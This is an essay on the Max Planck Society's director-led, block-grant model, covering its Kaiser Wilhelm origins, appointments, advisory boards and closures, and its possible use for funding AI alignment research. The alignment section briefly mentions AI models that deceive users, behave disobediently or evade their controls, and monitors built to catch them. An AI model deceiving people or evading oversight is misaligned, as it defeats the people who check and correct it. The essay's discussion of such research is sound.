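# Director-led autonomy in publicly funded research institutes: the Max Planck model and its use for AI alignment research

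## Public research money, independence and the Max Planck Society

In a director-led research institute, one or a few appointed scientists largely control the research subjects, staff and budget. The best-known examples belong to the Max Planck Society, a German association that runs more than 80 institutes for basic research. Governments provide most of the society's money, but its scientists decide what to study. The society was founded in 1948 as the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which dated from 1911. Under its guiding rule, the Harnack principle, it first chooses an outstanding scientist and then builds an institute around that person.

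This old arrangement might also suit AI alignment research. Companies build the most capable AI systems and governments want the benefits, but somebody has to find out whether the systems reliably do what people intend. Whether a state could fund that work without interfering in it depends partly on who appoints the scientists, who reviews them and who can cut off the money.

### Three ways to pay for an answer

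A government that wants to know whether a common pesticide harms bees can study the question in its own laboratory. A ministry or agency employs the scientists, sets their tasks and decides, within the law, when to publish their reports. Germany's Robert Koch Institute, which tracks infectious diseases under the federal health ministry, works this way. Government laboratories suit work that must continue even if no one finds it exciting, such as surveillance, testing and maintaining technical standards. But a scientist who suspects that a different chemical is harming bees needs a superior's agreement to investigate it.

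The government can also pay for a project through a project grant. A university biologist, for example, proposes three years of work, a funding body sends the proposal to other scientists for comment, and a panel ranks it against competing proposals. The biologist picks the question, but the funder may have restricted the competition to certain themes, the reviewers must find the plan convincing before the work begins, and the money runs out on a known date. When the government sets only the total budget and a separate body chooses the projects, this is usually called arm's-length funding. It keeps ministers out of decisions about individual proposals, but the biologist must still guess what a panel will like. If she expects reviewers to object to a ten-year study of bee colonies, she will probably never propose one.

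The government can also give an institution a single sum, called a block grant, and let the institution divide it. The director of an insect institute who becomes curious about pesticides can then start studying them immediately, using people and equipment she already has. If scientists inside the institution also control appointments and budgets, the arrangement amounts to scientific self-governance. The government decides in advance how much to give, for how long and on what legal conditions, and it keeps the power to change those decisions later.

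### The Max Planck Society in figures

Most institutions, including the Max Planck Society, mix these forms of funding, though the block grant is the Society's main source of income. The table shows its income for 2025, calculated from the *Jahresabschluss* (annual accounts) in its latest annual report.

| Source of income, 2025 | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Block grant: federal government | 1,234.2 | 45.0% |
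| Block grant: German states | 953.8 | 34.8% |
| Other institutional grants | 24.5 | 0.9% |
| Project grants | 344.0 | 12.5% |
| Own revenue and other income | 185.8 | 6.8% |
| Total | 2,742.3 | 100% |

The total leaves out €276.7 million of unspent money from 2024, which the accounts record as income a second time. It also leaves out two institutes that are separate legal entities and keep their own books. The federal government and the states split the basic grant equally, except for the plasma physics institute, where the federal government pays 90 percent, so the federal figure is larger. Institutional grants make up about 81 percent of the total. This is a minimum for the public share, because some project funding is also public. The Max Planck Society's *Facts and Figures* lists public and private contributors and the European Union as sources of project funding.

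This money supports 85 institutes and facilities, including four institutes outside Germany, according to the Max Planck Society's *Profile and vision*. The same page lists 31 Nobel laureates, a count that includes scientists of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, according to the Max Planck Society's brochure *Insight must precede application*. In 2025 the Max Planck Society employed an average of 20,185 people. Of these, 6,586 were scientists, 3,301 were doctoral researchers, 8,848 were non-scientific staff, and the rest were student and research assistants. The brochure gives a total workforce of about 26,000, but the society's broader headcounts include guest scientists and scholarship holders.

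Directors are a small group within this workforce, and the society appoints new ones slowly. It appointed nine in 2025, four women and five men (Max Planck Society, *Positive trend in women in science leadership positions continues*). Each director normally leads one department, and the number of directors varies widely between institutes. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne has two directors and 48 researchers, and had a budget of €6.9 million in 2024 (MPIfG, *Facts and Figures*). The largest institute, the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences in Göttingen, has 13 departments and more than 1,000 people (Max Planck Society, *Organization*).

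Directors have unusually broad freedom in how they use these resources. Research in Germany, a portal that promotes the country to foreign scientists, describes heads of institutes as having "complete autonomy" in choosing staff, subject matter and partners. This is promotional language, and directors still work within budgets that others approve. The society's Senate adopts the overall budget, opens and closes institutes and departments, and appoints directors for life. Scientists prepare the Senate's scientific decisions through expert recommendations, but the Max Planck Society's list of Senate members for 2025 also includes the federal research minister, Bavaria's science minister, the chief financial officer of Siemens and the chair of Deutsche Telekom's supervisory board. Under this form of self-governance, scientists have the leading role in the Senate, but politicians and business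 executives also vote.

### Who might bend the research

Politicians, industry and the people who run an institute can all put pressure on its research. They can influence which questions researchers study or whether anyone outside the institute sees the results.

An agriculture minister who has just approved a pesticide would rather not see evidence that it kills bees. In a government laboratory, the minister can leave the study out of the work plan or withhold the report. Project funding makes this harder, though a ministry can still announce a programme on crop yields and none on pollinators. If an institute has a block grant, the minister has less targeted options, such as cutting or delaying the grant, changing the law, or influencing who becomes director.

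The historians Balcar and Renn point out in *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG* that the Max Planck Society, unlike its predecessor, depended largely on public grants from the start. On 27 November 2026 it joined four other research organisations in asking the federal and state governments to keep a promised funding increase of 3 percent a year. The appeal, the Helmholtz Association's *Keine Innovation ohne Wissenschaft*, came a week before a scheduled meeting of the Joint Science Conference, where federal and state ministers settle common research funding. The signatories argue largely on economic grounds, describing the increase as a reason for talent, capital and companies to stay in Germany and science as a means of economic renewal. They also insist that breakthroughs grow out of free research and cannot be produced on demand.

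A request for money does not change a research programme, so this is not interference. Still, organisations that choose their own subjects evidently feel a need to justify themselves in terms that finance ministers like, and over many years that could make some subjects easier to defend than others. Longer funding commitments would ease the problem. The conference has adopted a joint declaration on planning certainty to 2040, according to bildungsklick's *Gemeinsame Wissenschaftskonferenz verabschiedet Rahmenvereinbarung*, but its value will depend on the budgets that follow.

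The pesticide's manufacturer has no vote on the public budget, but it can offer scientists project money, samples, sales records and jobs. It can fund a study of spraying techniques and refuse to fund one on toxicity. It can share data on condition that its lawyers see the manuscript before a journal does. Even without falsifying anything, a researcher who hopes for a second grant may choose not to publish an awkward result.

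In 2025 the Max Planck Society earned €10.8 million from research, development and the use of its facilities, and €5.6 million from licences and know-how, together well under 1 percent of its income. These sums suggest that it depends little on private money, but they do not capture all of it, because the accounts put project grants from every kind of sponsor on one line. A laboratory can also depend on a company without taking its money, for example if it cannot work without a data set that only the company holds.

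Protection from ministers and manufacturers does not limit the director's power, and may well increase it. A young researcher whose bee counts contradict the theory that made the director famous, for example, would still rely on that director for a contract, access to the colonies and a recommendation to the next employer. The result may never be published. Perhaps more often, the researcher expects trouble and picks another topic. Unchecked power can also lead to bullying or arbitrary dismissal, which drive out the people most willing to disagree.

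The society checks a department's science mainly through a scientific advisory board, a panel of outside scientists that regularly reviews each institute's work. The board can recognise weak research, but it is less able to notice when researchers were too afraid to start a study.

Measures against one of these dangers can worsen another. Closer supervision by a ministry would restrain a bad director, but it would also give a bad minister a way to interfere. Industry sponsorship makes an institute less dependent on the state and more dependent on sponsors. Short terms for directors would limit their power over staff, but a director who needs reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. An institute cannot maximise its independence from everyone at once, so its founders have to choose whose influence they most want to prevent and accept some influence from others.

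### Alignment research and its awkward position

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably act as intended and how to detect when they do not. It is needed because developers train a model on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up in the code what it will do in a new situation. Alignment researchers test models for deceptive or disobedient behaviour, study the internal computations that lead to an answer, look for training methods that give more dependable results, and build monitors that catch a system misbehaving in use.

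Alignment research needs skilled people, whom AI companies also compete to hire, and compute, the computing power to train, run or study models. Above all, it needs access to frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and the kind of access affects what researchers can learn. Someone who can only type questions into a model can discover that it misbehaves. Investigating the internal cause normally requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Finding out which step of training produced the behaviour requires training records or the means to repeat part of the training. Companies can let researchers query a model while withholding the rest.

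In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the leading work in AI now happens inside companies, which have data, computing power and engineers that universities struggle to match. Companies also keep more of their frontier models secret, which makes it harder for academics to examine the models, reproduce results or dispute the companies' claims. Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities should concentrate on judging the quality of research, keeping knowledge transparent and reproducible, and acting as a counterweight to private interests, rather than trying to compete at the frontier.

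Both are senior academics at the National University of Singapore, so they have a stake in universities keeping a role. Their diagnosis is still plausible, but their remedy only partly fits alignment research. A university can check a published proof without permission, but it needs the owner's consent to look inside a closed model. A counterweight that needs the company's consent for each measurement is in much the same position as the bee laboratory with its borrowed data. A block grant doesn't solve this, because it pays for staff and computers but gives no right of access to someone else's model.

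The results can be unwelcome to several parties. A company about to release a model loses time and money if outsiders find that the model deceives users or evades its controls. A careful study may also find that a safety method does not work after the company has told customers and regulators that it does. The company can dispute the study or give the researchers less access next time.

Governments also have a stake in AI, because they hope it will bring growth, use it in their own offices and armed forces, and worry about falling behind other countries. The German research organisations play on that worry in their November appeal, warning that whoever cannot develop and run key technologies becomes dependent. A finding that a widely used system is unsafe, or that a new generation of models should be delayed, conflicts with these interests. Several governments have set up bodies that test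 advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute, but those bodies work under a minister or an agency that shares these interests.

Reassuring results can be unwelcome too. A government that has justified strict rules by the danger of AI may not want to learn that one of the dangers was overstated. Pressure against such results may also come from inside an alignment institute if its budget and prestige depend on the problem being serious.

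The question is whether public money can support alignment research for decades without ministers or AI companies choosing its questions or withholding its results, while keeping the scientists in charge accountable. The Max Planck Society is the natural source of evidence because it has long tried something similar on a large scale in other fields. The comparison is imperfect because an alignment researcher may have to go back to an AI company for every new model, whereas a chemist with a block grant can buy a spectrometer and have no further obligation to the manufacturer.

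## Origins of the director principle in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society

Adolf von Harnack, for whom the Harnack principle is named, was a Protestant theologian and church historian who also ran the Royal Library in Berlin. In November 1909 he wrote a memorandum to Kaiser Wilhelm II proposing research institutes separate from the universities, mainly for the natural sciences. According to the Max Planck Society's *Adolf Harnack’s memorandum for a reform of German science*, he argued that industry faced technical problems that nobody could solve without more basic research in chemistry and physics.

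Harnack also appealed to national rivalry. *Wissenschaftsförderung im Deutschen Kaiserreich* (Adam, 2015) describes how he cited the Carnegie Institution of Washington and the Rockefeller Institute in New York as examples of what a competitor was spending. Harnack wrote that people now attached a nationality to every scientific result, so leadership in the natural sciences had political value. This was a good argument for public money, but it also gave the state a reason to care what the scientists did with it. *Harnacks „Großbetrieb der Wissenschaft“ in der Kaiser-Wilhelm-/Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (Trischler, 2015) reports that Harnack still wanted to protect research from "clique and capital", by which he meant politicians, officials, industry and high finance.

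The universities and the Prussian Academy of Sciences had their own claims on any new money. Between 1871 and 1910 the number of students at German universities rose by 267 percent, but the number of full professors rose by only 45 percent. Laitko (2015), in *Das Harnack-Prinzip als institutionelles Markenzeichen*, explains how Harnack got round these competing claims. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the statesman behind Berlin University, had left a fragment that mentioned "auxiliary institutes" beside the university and the academy, and Harnack presented his own institutes as the missing part of Humboldt's plan. But Humboldt had called these institutes "lifeless", and his only examples were theatres for dissecting humans and animals, which scholars from the university and the academy would share. Laitko calls Harnack's reading a useful legend. Harnack helped to write the speech in which the Kaiser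 repeated it, at the university's centenary on 11 October 1910. In the same speech the Kaiser promised to found a society bearing his name, as The Spectator (1910) reported that week.

### The founding and the donors

Eighty-three voting members, including many leading industrialists, attended the founding meeting in Berlin on 11 January 1911, according to the Max Planck Society's *The founding of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*. The new body was legally a registered association, a private organisation with paying members. The Kaiser became its patron, which gave it prestige and attracted donors. On 23 January its first senate elected Harnack president, a part-time post he held until his death in 1930.

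Joining the Kaiser Wilhelm Society cost either 20,000 marks plus 1,000 marks a year or a single payment of 40,000 marks. The industrialist Walther Rathenau had suggested annual fees of 50 to 100 marks, which would have let people of ordinary means join, but the other organisers disagreed. Adam describes the result as an exclusive club for millionaires, and 140 of the 175 Prussian donors were millionaires. Most were bankers and industrialists. The great landowners and army officers, regarded as the pillars of the Prussian state, gave almost nothing.

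The donors put up 11.2 million marks, though many needed prompting. Prussian officials used tax records to list the richest people in each district and then visited them in person. Anyone who gave more than 100,000 marks received a personal letter of thanks from the Kaiser. Of the 37 Prussian bankers who gave, 17 were Jewish, and the historian Olaf Matthes suggests that the Jewish bankers were partly attracted by the prospect of Jewish scientists holding the kind of senior posts that Berlin University denied them.

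Harnack had wanted the state and private donors to pay equal shares. The Prussian finance ministry refused because it feared an open-ended commitment. Instead, Prussia provided free building land and paid the directors' salaries, while the society paid to build and run the institutes. The society therefore used public money and public officials from the start. Peter-Christian Witt, a historian who studied the society's early accounts, concluded that its image as a purely charitable foundation is wrong.

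### How the state became the main funder

The society was rich before the First World War. In 1913/14 it took in 2.7 million marks and spent only 800,000. Admission fees and members' gifts brought in almost 1.8 million, and interest on the endowment more than 450,000. This surplus meant it could go against the wishes of a minister or a donor without endangering its finances.

The endowment could have made the society less dependent on the state, but it consisted largely of loans to the state, and the society lost almost all of it through the war and the inflation that followed. The society had bought government bonds in line with the investment rules for charitable funds, and during the war it put almost 10 million marks, nearly half its capital, into war loans. In autumn 1922 the senate sold the society's bonds and bought shares, which the law forbade, but this saved very little. The society's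 assets fell from 10.5 million marks in 1914 to about 400,000 on 1 January 1924.

From then on the society needed new money every year. Subsidies from the national and Prussian governments rose from about 1 million marks in 1924/25 to about 4.4 million in 1929/30. Industry contributed 2.0 million in 1929/30 (Hachtmann 2007, *Der Ertrag eines erfolgreichen Wissenschaftsmanagements*). Interest brought in almost 250,000 marks that year. Membership rose from 418 in 1926 to 892 in 1930, but the society had abolished the admission fee, and annual dues came to only about 50,000 marks.

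By about 1930, governments were paying more than twice as much as industry, though the balance varied widely between institutes. Hachtmann, who followed their budgets up to 1944, considers industry's grants vital to the institutes for coal, iron, metal and leather research. The government money was not secure. During the Depression, both the national government and Prussia cut their grants while income from membership dues was falling, according to the Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society*.

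### How a remark became a principle

In the 1909 memorandum, Harnack asked for a director who had already achieved great things in experimental science. He wanted as few other scholars as possible to hold posts for life and many places for young researchers, so that an institute could always take up new questions. Lüst (2015), a former president of the Max Planck Society, treats this passage in *Der Antriebsmotor der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* as the guiding principle for founding institutes. But Harnack was describing how to staff an institute, and he did not yet claim that the director should be chosen before the subject.

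In 1928, at the society's general meeting in Munich, Harnack said the director was so important that one could also say "the society chooses a director and builds an institute around him". In 1930 Friedrich Glum, the society's chief administrator, made this a rule. According to Glum, Harnack had often said that the society should find the outstanding man first, rather than build an institute and then look for a suitable man to run it.

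In 1932 the physicist Max Planck, who had succeeded Harnack as president, described the director as the soul of the institute, who chose its tasks and took responsibility for its work. Within the statutes and his budget, the director was "master in the house". Planck's view of who was in charge of an institute has stayed linked ever since to the earlier idea of how to found one.

Glum's essay was more balanced than its most famous sentence. He wrote that group institutes, in which several scientists worked independently side by side, had often proved useful, and that directors did not outrank the society's other "scientific members". The title of scientific member originated with the chemist Richard Willstätter. When the society wanted him for its chemistry institute, which already had a director, he insisted on a contract that guaranteed his independence. The society later extended the same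 status to its other institutes so that directors would not be the only independent researchers there.

In 1929 the society also gave its directors a collective voice by creating a Scientific Council with three sections. The council increased their influence with the president, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adolf von Harnack*. This was an early form of scientific self-governance, because directors who already ran their own institutes could now act together on matters affecting the whole society. But it was weak, since governments and companies still supplied most of the money, and in 1937 the senate adopted ministry-drafted statutes that imposed the Nazi "leader principle" on the society.

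### Donor, subject or person

Glum's rule does not describe the society's early institutes very well. The banker Leopold Koppel pledged about 1 million marks for an institute of physical chemistry and wanted the chemist Fritz Haber to run it. The society accepted the money, the subject and the director together, and the institute opened in October 1912.

Two years later Haber showed that a director's freedom does not necessarily keep the state out. In the first year of the war he turned the whole institute to research on poison gas, and no general had to overrule him because he wanted to do the work. From 1916 the institute reported directly to the army high command, and Trischler notes that it employed more than 1,500 people at times.

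A donor's influence was even clearer in Rome, where the art collector Henriette Hertz gave the society a palace, a library and an endowment for an institute of art history on condition that Ernst Steinmann become its first director. The society agreed after some hesitation. Lüst counts this as an early exception to the Harnack principle.

In biology, the society chose the subject before the director. It began a preparatory inquiry in 1911, and Theodor Boveri, the intended director, designed an institute with five departments. Boveri withdrew in May 1913, mainly because of poor health, but the society kept most of his plan. His replacement, Carl Correns, was a shy man who disliked administration, and all five department heads ran their own research as equals. Laitko argues that the Harnack principle still applied fully to each department. That is a reasonable reading of how the scientists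 worked, but it means that the institute as a whole was not built around its director.

Albert Einstein's physics institute is the best early example of choosing the person first. In 1913 Harnack and Planck set out to bring Einstein to Berlin and offered him his own institute. The war delayed it. The senate founded the institute on 6 July 1917, on a proposal from Haber, Planck and three colleagues, according to *To Adolf von Harnack* (1929), in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. Even this institute had a donor, since the society had planned it jointly with Koppel's foundation, according to Harnack's letter to Einstein, *From Adolf von Harnack* (1917).

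But after choosing Einstein, the society built almost nothing around him. The institute's address was the attic of his Berlin home. It moved into its own building only in 1938, under a different director, five years after Einstein had moved to the United States.

Ludwig Prandtl laid the foundations of aerodynamics, and his reputation mattered greatly, but the society secured the money for his institute only after a university tried to hire him away. Harnack was interested in taking over Prandtl's testing station in Göttingen as early as 1911, so the society had both a person and a subject, but the Prussian finance minister blocked the building that Prandtl hoped to start in 1914. During the war the armed forces wanted better aircraft, and Prandtl was able to expand, though only in aviation research. The technical university in Munich offered him a professorship in 1920 and tried again in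 1922. To keep him, Glum obtained the equivalent of 100,000 gold marks from the national government and the same amount from a Berlin industrialist, and the society founded the institute in 1923.

Lüst, in a passage Laitko quotes, said that the society had followed the "pure" Harnack principle in only a few cases, including Einstein's. Normally it discussed promising research first and then asked whether an outstanding scientist was available to lead it. If none was, it did not found the institute. Adolf Butenandt, president of the Max Planck Society from 1960 to 1972, said that it had given up some highly desirable institutes for this reason.

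I think this is a more accurate version of the principle than Glum's.

 The scientist need not come first, but without the right scientist a good subject and a willing donor are not enough.

### The historians' dispute

Given this record, several historians have asked whether the principle deserves its name. Rudolf Vierhaus, a longtime director of the Max Planck Institute for History, proposed dropping the term "Harnack principle" in 1989. He found no precise definition for it, and he doubted that Harnack would have called his Munich remark the guiding rule of the institutes. Every decision to found an institute had involved a series of arguments.

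Rüdiger vom Bruch went further in 2000, asking whether closer study might show that the formula, though influential, had somewhat hindered the development of German research outside the universities. The early cases do not settle the question. In them, the society often departed from the formula, so it is hard to credit or blame the formula for the results.

Trischler treats the principle as an invented tradition, a story about the past that an institution can adapt to present needs. Laitko is more sympathetic and calls the principle an institutional trademark, because Max Planck institutes differ so much in size, subject and organisation that the society needs a shared phrase to express what they have in common. People use the phrase in different but related senses. Laitko also thinks there is a real argument behind the principle.

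Butenandt defended the Max Planck Society's model in the early 1970s by arguing that research at the limits of knowledge has to leave reliable methods behind and risk failure, so nobody can write it up beforehand as a project with a timetable and a budget. Funders therefore have to judge the researcher rather than the plan. Laitko quotes a description in which the society calls this "high trust" funding, in contrast to "low trust" project grants, and says that it can give a director 20 to 30 years of independent research.

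This is a good reason to fund people rather than plans, at least in fields where the methods are still uncertain, but a weaker reason to give one person control over everybody else's work. Laitko recounts the case of Anneliese Maier, one of the world's leading historians of late medieval thought, who hoped to build a department at the institute in Rome after it reopened in 1953. The society's leaders recognised her importance, but the incoming director did not want her. The director principle, though meant to make room for outstanding scholars, gave him the final say over staff. In 1954 the society instead made Maier a scientific member without an institute and supported her from a special fund.

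The defence also depends on unconditional funding. Heinz Staab, then president of the Max Planck Society, warned in 1987 that relying too heavily on project grants would endanger the institutes' freedom to choose their own questions. Laitko agrees, and expects that the Harnack principle would become merely an ineffective appeal to tradition without guaranteed basic funding.

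## The life of a department: appointment, outside review and closure

Suppose a Max Planck institute for animal behaviour has four directors, and the one who studies bird migration will retire in five years. Her department will normally close when she retires. The Max Planck Society can then appoint another migration expert, move into a different field such as animal sleep, or spend the money at another institute.

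### Choosing a field and a person

Balcar and Renn report that the Max Planck Society's 1948 statutes gave each institute the right to appoint its director. The Scientific Council made a proposal only if the institute could not or would not. The society then began to found many new institutes, which had nobody in place to choose a director. In 1964 it gave a formal advisory role to the council's three Sections, which now cover biology and medicine; chemistry, physics and technology; and the human sciences.

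The Max Planck Society's statutes, the *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020), govern the current procedure. The directors of the animal behaviour institute propose a candidate to the president, who passes the name to the chair of the relevant Section. According to the society, the Section then sets up a commission to prepare the Senate's decision using expert recommendations.

In *A different kind of excellence* (de Knecht, 2018), Arturo Zychlinsky, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Infection Biology in Berlin, described the next steps. A committee of directors and outside professors invites candidates to a symposium, where they must show how good they are. The committee may nominate one of them or nobody. The directors in the Section then vote, and the Senate makes the final decision. Elected representatives of the research staff also take part in appointment committees,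 according to the Max Planck Society's *Representatives of the scientific staff*.

Section members who work at the institute that made the proposal may not vote on it. The Senate should not appoint anyone against the Section's will. This makes it hard for the ministers and executives in the Senate to appoint a scientist of their own choosing to an existing institute, although they can help to reject one.

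Ideas for a new field can come from outside the society. Lüst recalls that in the 1970s the president of the Federal Social Court proposed an institute of social law. Members of the society's own biology and medicine Section suggested one for psycholinguistics, the study of how the mind handles language. The society had no money to spare, so it began with project groups, small units whose work it could observe before committing to an institute.

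The society then had to negotiate with the scientists it wanted, and in two cases it put their wishes about location above those of the states that would help to pay. The court's president wanted the social law institute in Kassel, and the German states preferred North Rhine-Westphalia. But Hans Zacher, the intended director, taught in Munich and did not want to leave, so the institute went there. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt wanted to keep his ties to the University of Nijmegen. North Rhine-Westphalia pressed for a site in Kleve, just across the German border, but the society founded his institute in the Netherlands.

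A director's appointment has two parts, though people often describe it as lifelong. The new director becomes a scientific member of the society, a position that lasts until retirement age. The society normally grants the right to lead a department for a limited period. Lüst says it set this period at seven years in 1972, but the 2020 statutes contain no figure. At the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology, the society's Executive Committee decides whether to renew the right to lead a department. This committee consists of the president, the vice-presidents, the treasurer and a few other senators, and no government representative sits on it by right.

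Those who decide on renewal must aim for continuity. A director who loses the department still has a right to conditions for independent research. Zychlinsky said that the society's trust in a director, once given, lasts "for twenty years or more", which suggests that renewal is normal.

### What a director controls

If the society chooses animal sleep as a department's subject, the new director decides which questions to study, in what order and how. She hires and dismisses her staff within the society's general employment rules. She drafts a budget request, decides how to spend the approved money and manages the department's equipment.

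A director chooses her department's research subject, but her financial powers are limited. She cannot take out loans, buy land or make commitments that the budget does not cover. She needs the Executive Committee's consent to accept outside money, unless the committee has given a general authorisation. The committee can also restrict her spending powers in an individual case for important reasons.

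This freedom lets a director leave the field the society hired her for. Zychlinsky gave the example of Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, the Nobel laureate who discovered key genes for development and later moved from fruit flies to fish. He said that scientists who tell a funding body they want to switch fields do not get the grant. He was defending his own employer, but the contrast is believable because reviewers of project grants judge applicants partly on their record in the field.

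The director shares decisions about the whole institute with her three colleagues. By default they decide by majority vote, but institutes can set other rules. According to Laitko, Lüst argued in 1972 that uniform by-laws made no sense for such different institutes. The by-laws of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne (MPIfG 2012) limit a director's control over hiring. The directors should agree before they give a scientist a permanent contract. If they cannot, they need the consent of a vice-president of the Max Planck Society. When only two directors are in office, they must decide unanimously or call in the vice-president.

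One director also serves as managing director. At the social anthropology institute, the term is usually two years. In Cologne, the managing director runs day-to-day business, submits the agreed budget and represents the institute to the society, but does not choose the other directors' research.

### From one director to several

Around 1960 the society had about fifty institutes, and a single director normally led each one. According to Lüst, the founding of the Institute for Plasma Physics, then the society's largest, started a debate about whether one person should lead an institute that large. In 1964 the society added a paragraph on collegial leadership to its statutes. The Senate approved the first by-laws for collegial leadership in 1970, for the Institute for Immunobiology. All the institutes now have collegial leadership, which Lüst considers the most important structural change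 in the society's hundred-year history.

De Knecht's article dates shared leadership to reforms in the 1980s. The list of amendments in the statutes fits Lüst's account better, because the society amended the statutes in 1964 and 1972 but not between 1978 and 1992. Individual institutes may still have adopted shared leadership in the 1980s.

The reform of 1972 began as a dispute over the rights of researchers who were not directors. Influenced by the student movement, these researchers wanted directors, researchers and other staff to have a third of the votes each, a rule they knew from the universities. Lüst, the incoming president, refused but offered them elected representatives in the Sections and the Senate. Eleven directors opposed even this and held a sit-in at the society's headquarters in Munich.

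The general meeting usually approves whatever the leadership has prepared, but Balcar and Renn report that in 1972 the leadership feared it would miss the two-thirds majority needed for the reform. An appeal by Gerhard Stoltenberg, a former science minister, changed the mood. The reform also introduced the seven-year terms and required every institute to have a scientific advisory board.

### Review by outside scientists

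The Max Planck Society set up these boards gradually from the 1970s on, according to its *Scientific Advisory Boards*. The sleep department would first meet its board within about three years of starting research, and then normally every three years. The Max Planck Institute for Extraterrestrial Physics, for example, lists visits in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 on its *Boards and Committees* page.

Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023), an institute's advisory board normally has five to fifteen members, most of them from outside the society. The institute nominates at least two people for every vacant seat. A vice-president checks the list and can add names, and the president makes the final choice and may depart from the list. Members usually serve six years and can serve at most nine. The Max Planck Institute for Heart and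 Lung Research in Bad Nauheim reports on its *Scientific Advisory Board* page that its board meets every two years, and that 90 percent of the members come from other research institutes and more than half from abroad.

Before a visit, the institute sends the board a status report. Each department describes its methods, findings and plans in up to ten pages and marks up to five publications as its most important. The report also covers staff, money and how the institute handles conflicts. The board then spends several days on site. Its members hear talks and, where possible, meet the directors individually. They can also speak with doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, who may tell them about mistreatment as well as science.

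The board deliberates in private and has two months to send its report to the president, who asks the institute's directors for a detailed reply. At the next visit, the institute has to explain what it did about the recommendations. If the board finds a particularly serious problem, its chair also sends the president a confidential letter. The person concerned learns what the letter contains, but the institute's directors do not receive it as a group. The main report must at least allude to the problem.

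Every six years the society widens the review to a whole research field. At least two outside rapporteurs attend all the board meetings in that field and compare them. They then sit on a commission with the boards' chairs, a vice-president and the chair of the Section. The commission can recommend moving money within the field, and the vice-president presents the results to the Senate.

### What a bad report can change

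If the board concludes that the sleep department's work is poor, it can only advise, and the director keeps her right to choose subjects. After a clearly negative verdict, the Executive Committee can cut her budget if the president proposes it, but only as part of the review held every six years and normally by no more than 25 percent. A department whose work becomes poor just after such a review could therefore keep its full budget for almost six years, and at least three-quarters of it for some time after that.

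The president can order an extra review sooner, and the society can decline to renew the director's leadership when her term ends. The Senate can also remove her, but not if the Section objects, so other directors in her broad area of science can protect her.

This slowness is partly deliberate. If one disappointing review could close a department, the director would choose work that looked good every three years, much as a grant applicant does. But a bad appointment also takes a long time to correct, so the society depends heavily on choosing well at the start.

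Whether the board notices a problem depends on its members. In a specialised field, the few people able to judge a department often know its director, compete with her or hope to work with her. The rules exclude relatives, recent supervisors and current close collaborators. They also exclude anyone who reviews the director's work and has their own work reviewed by her within a year of the visit. The president decides case by case whether to allow people who have published with the director in the past six years or who compete with her.

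These rules deal with personal ties better than with shared assumptions. Specialists on animal sleep are likely to think the subject matters, and the institute itself nominates many of the candidates. The society tries to counter this by also appointing scientists whose work is less close to the institute's research, and the rapporteurs provide a wider comparison.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the boards are, because their reviews are confidential. Board members must keep what they learn secret indefinitely, and most of the institute's staff receive only a general account of the results. The Senate, including its government members, hears the conclusions about each research field. The public cannot find out how many departments received a bad report or what happened to them afterwards.

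### Retirement and closure

When the director retires, the society can close the department without taking anything away from her or declaring her work a failure. The Senate needs a two-thirds majority to close an independent department, and it must first hear the Section, which must ensure that the department's researchers can give their views. The Section can formally veto the removal of a director but not the closure of a department. The society may have to close even a successful department, for example because universities have widely taken up its subject and no longer need the society to support it.

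Balcar and Renn write that most retiring directors wanted a successor to continue their life's work, although they knew, at least in the case of other directors, that this was often scientifically unproductive.

Collegial leadership adds another obstacle, as Lüst admits. When a sole director leaves, the whole institute comes free at once. At the animal behaviour institute, three directors remain, and they have to agree on whom to nominate. They have an obvious interest in keeping the vacant post.

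The society closed units more readily when it was short of money. Its budget stopped growing in 1972, and during Lüst's twelve years as president the society closed 20 institutes, departments and other facilities. The closures freed 600 staff posts for project groups and other institutes.

One of the first closures was the institute for agricultural engineering in Bad Kreuznach. Three prominent members of parliament, each from a different party, had their constituencies there and sent Lüst harsh letters. One of them was a federal economics minister. The society closed the institute anyway, which is good evidence that it could resist local political pressure.

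A closure in Starnberg, near Munich, was far more controversial. In 1969 the society had founded an institute there for Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and philosopher, to study living conditions in the scientific and technical world. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas was its other director. The society planned to turn the institute into one for the social sciences after Weizsäcker left. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf agreed to become one of the directors, but he changed his mind at the last minute and stayed in England. The society then closed Weizsäcker's department, and Habermas left for Frankfurt. The society had already appointed the psychologist Franz Emanuel Weinert to lead a third department, and it gave him a new institute in Munich.

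Lüst defends the closure with the Harnack principle. When the Senate appointed Weizsäcker, it stated that the institute should not continue unless the society found a suitable successor. On this view, an institute built around one person should not automatically continue after that person's career ends.

The press debated the decision intensively, most prominently in *Der Spiegel*, and Lüst recalls personal attacks. One can object that Dahrendorf's refusal did not prove that nobody else was suitable. Through the decision, the society also lost Habermas, whose department it had not decided to close. Critics had some reason to suspect a political motive, because Starnberg researchers had helped to lead the campaign for a third of the votes, which Lüst had opposed.

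The Senate set its condition before the quarrel over votes, which is the best evidence against that suspicion. But the condition let the society's leaders decide who counted as suitable, so they could have closed an unwelcome department by finding no candidate suitable. Lüst's account does not show that they did, but he was defending his own decision.

Zacher, the social lawyer who had insisted on Munich, became president of the society in 1990. He argued that the Senate's external members gave the society's decisions public legitimacy and helped it carry out closures. The president's priorities also matter. Under Heinz Staab, president between Lüst and Zacher, the society concentrated on keeping existing institutes running. Balcar and Renn think this suited many directors, who were tired of debates about closures and redistribution.

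### How long renewal takes

The number of directors' posts that become vacant each year is roughly the number of directors divided by their average time in office. If the society has 300 directors, or between three and four for each of its 85 institutes and facilities, and they stay for 20 years on average, about 15 posts become vacant each year.

The number of directors cancels out of this calculation, leaving only the average tenure, so a society with 30 directors would need just as long. However, a new director may continue the old subject. If half of them do, the society needs about twice as long to make as many changes of field as it has posts.

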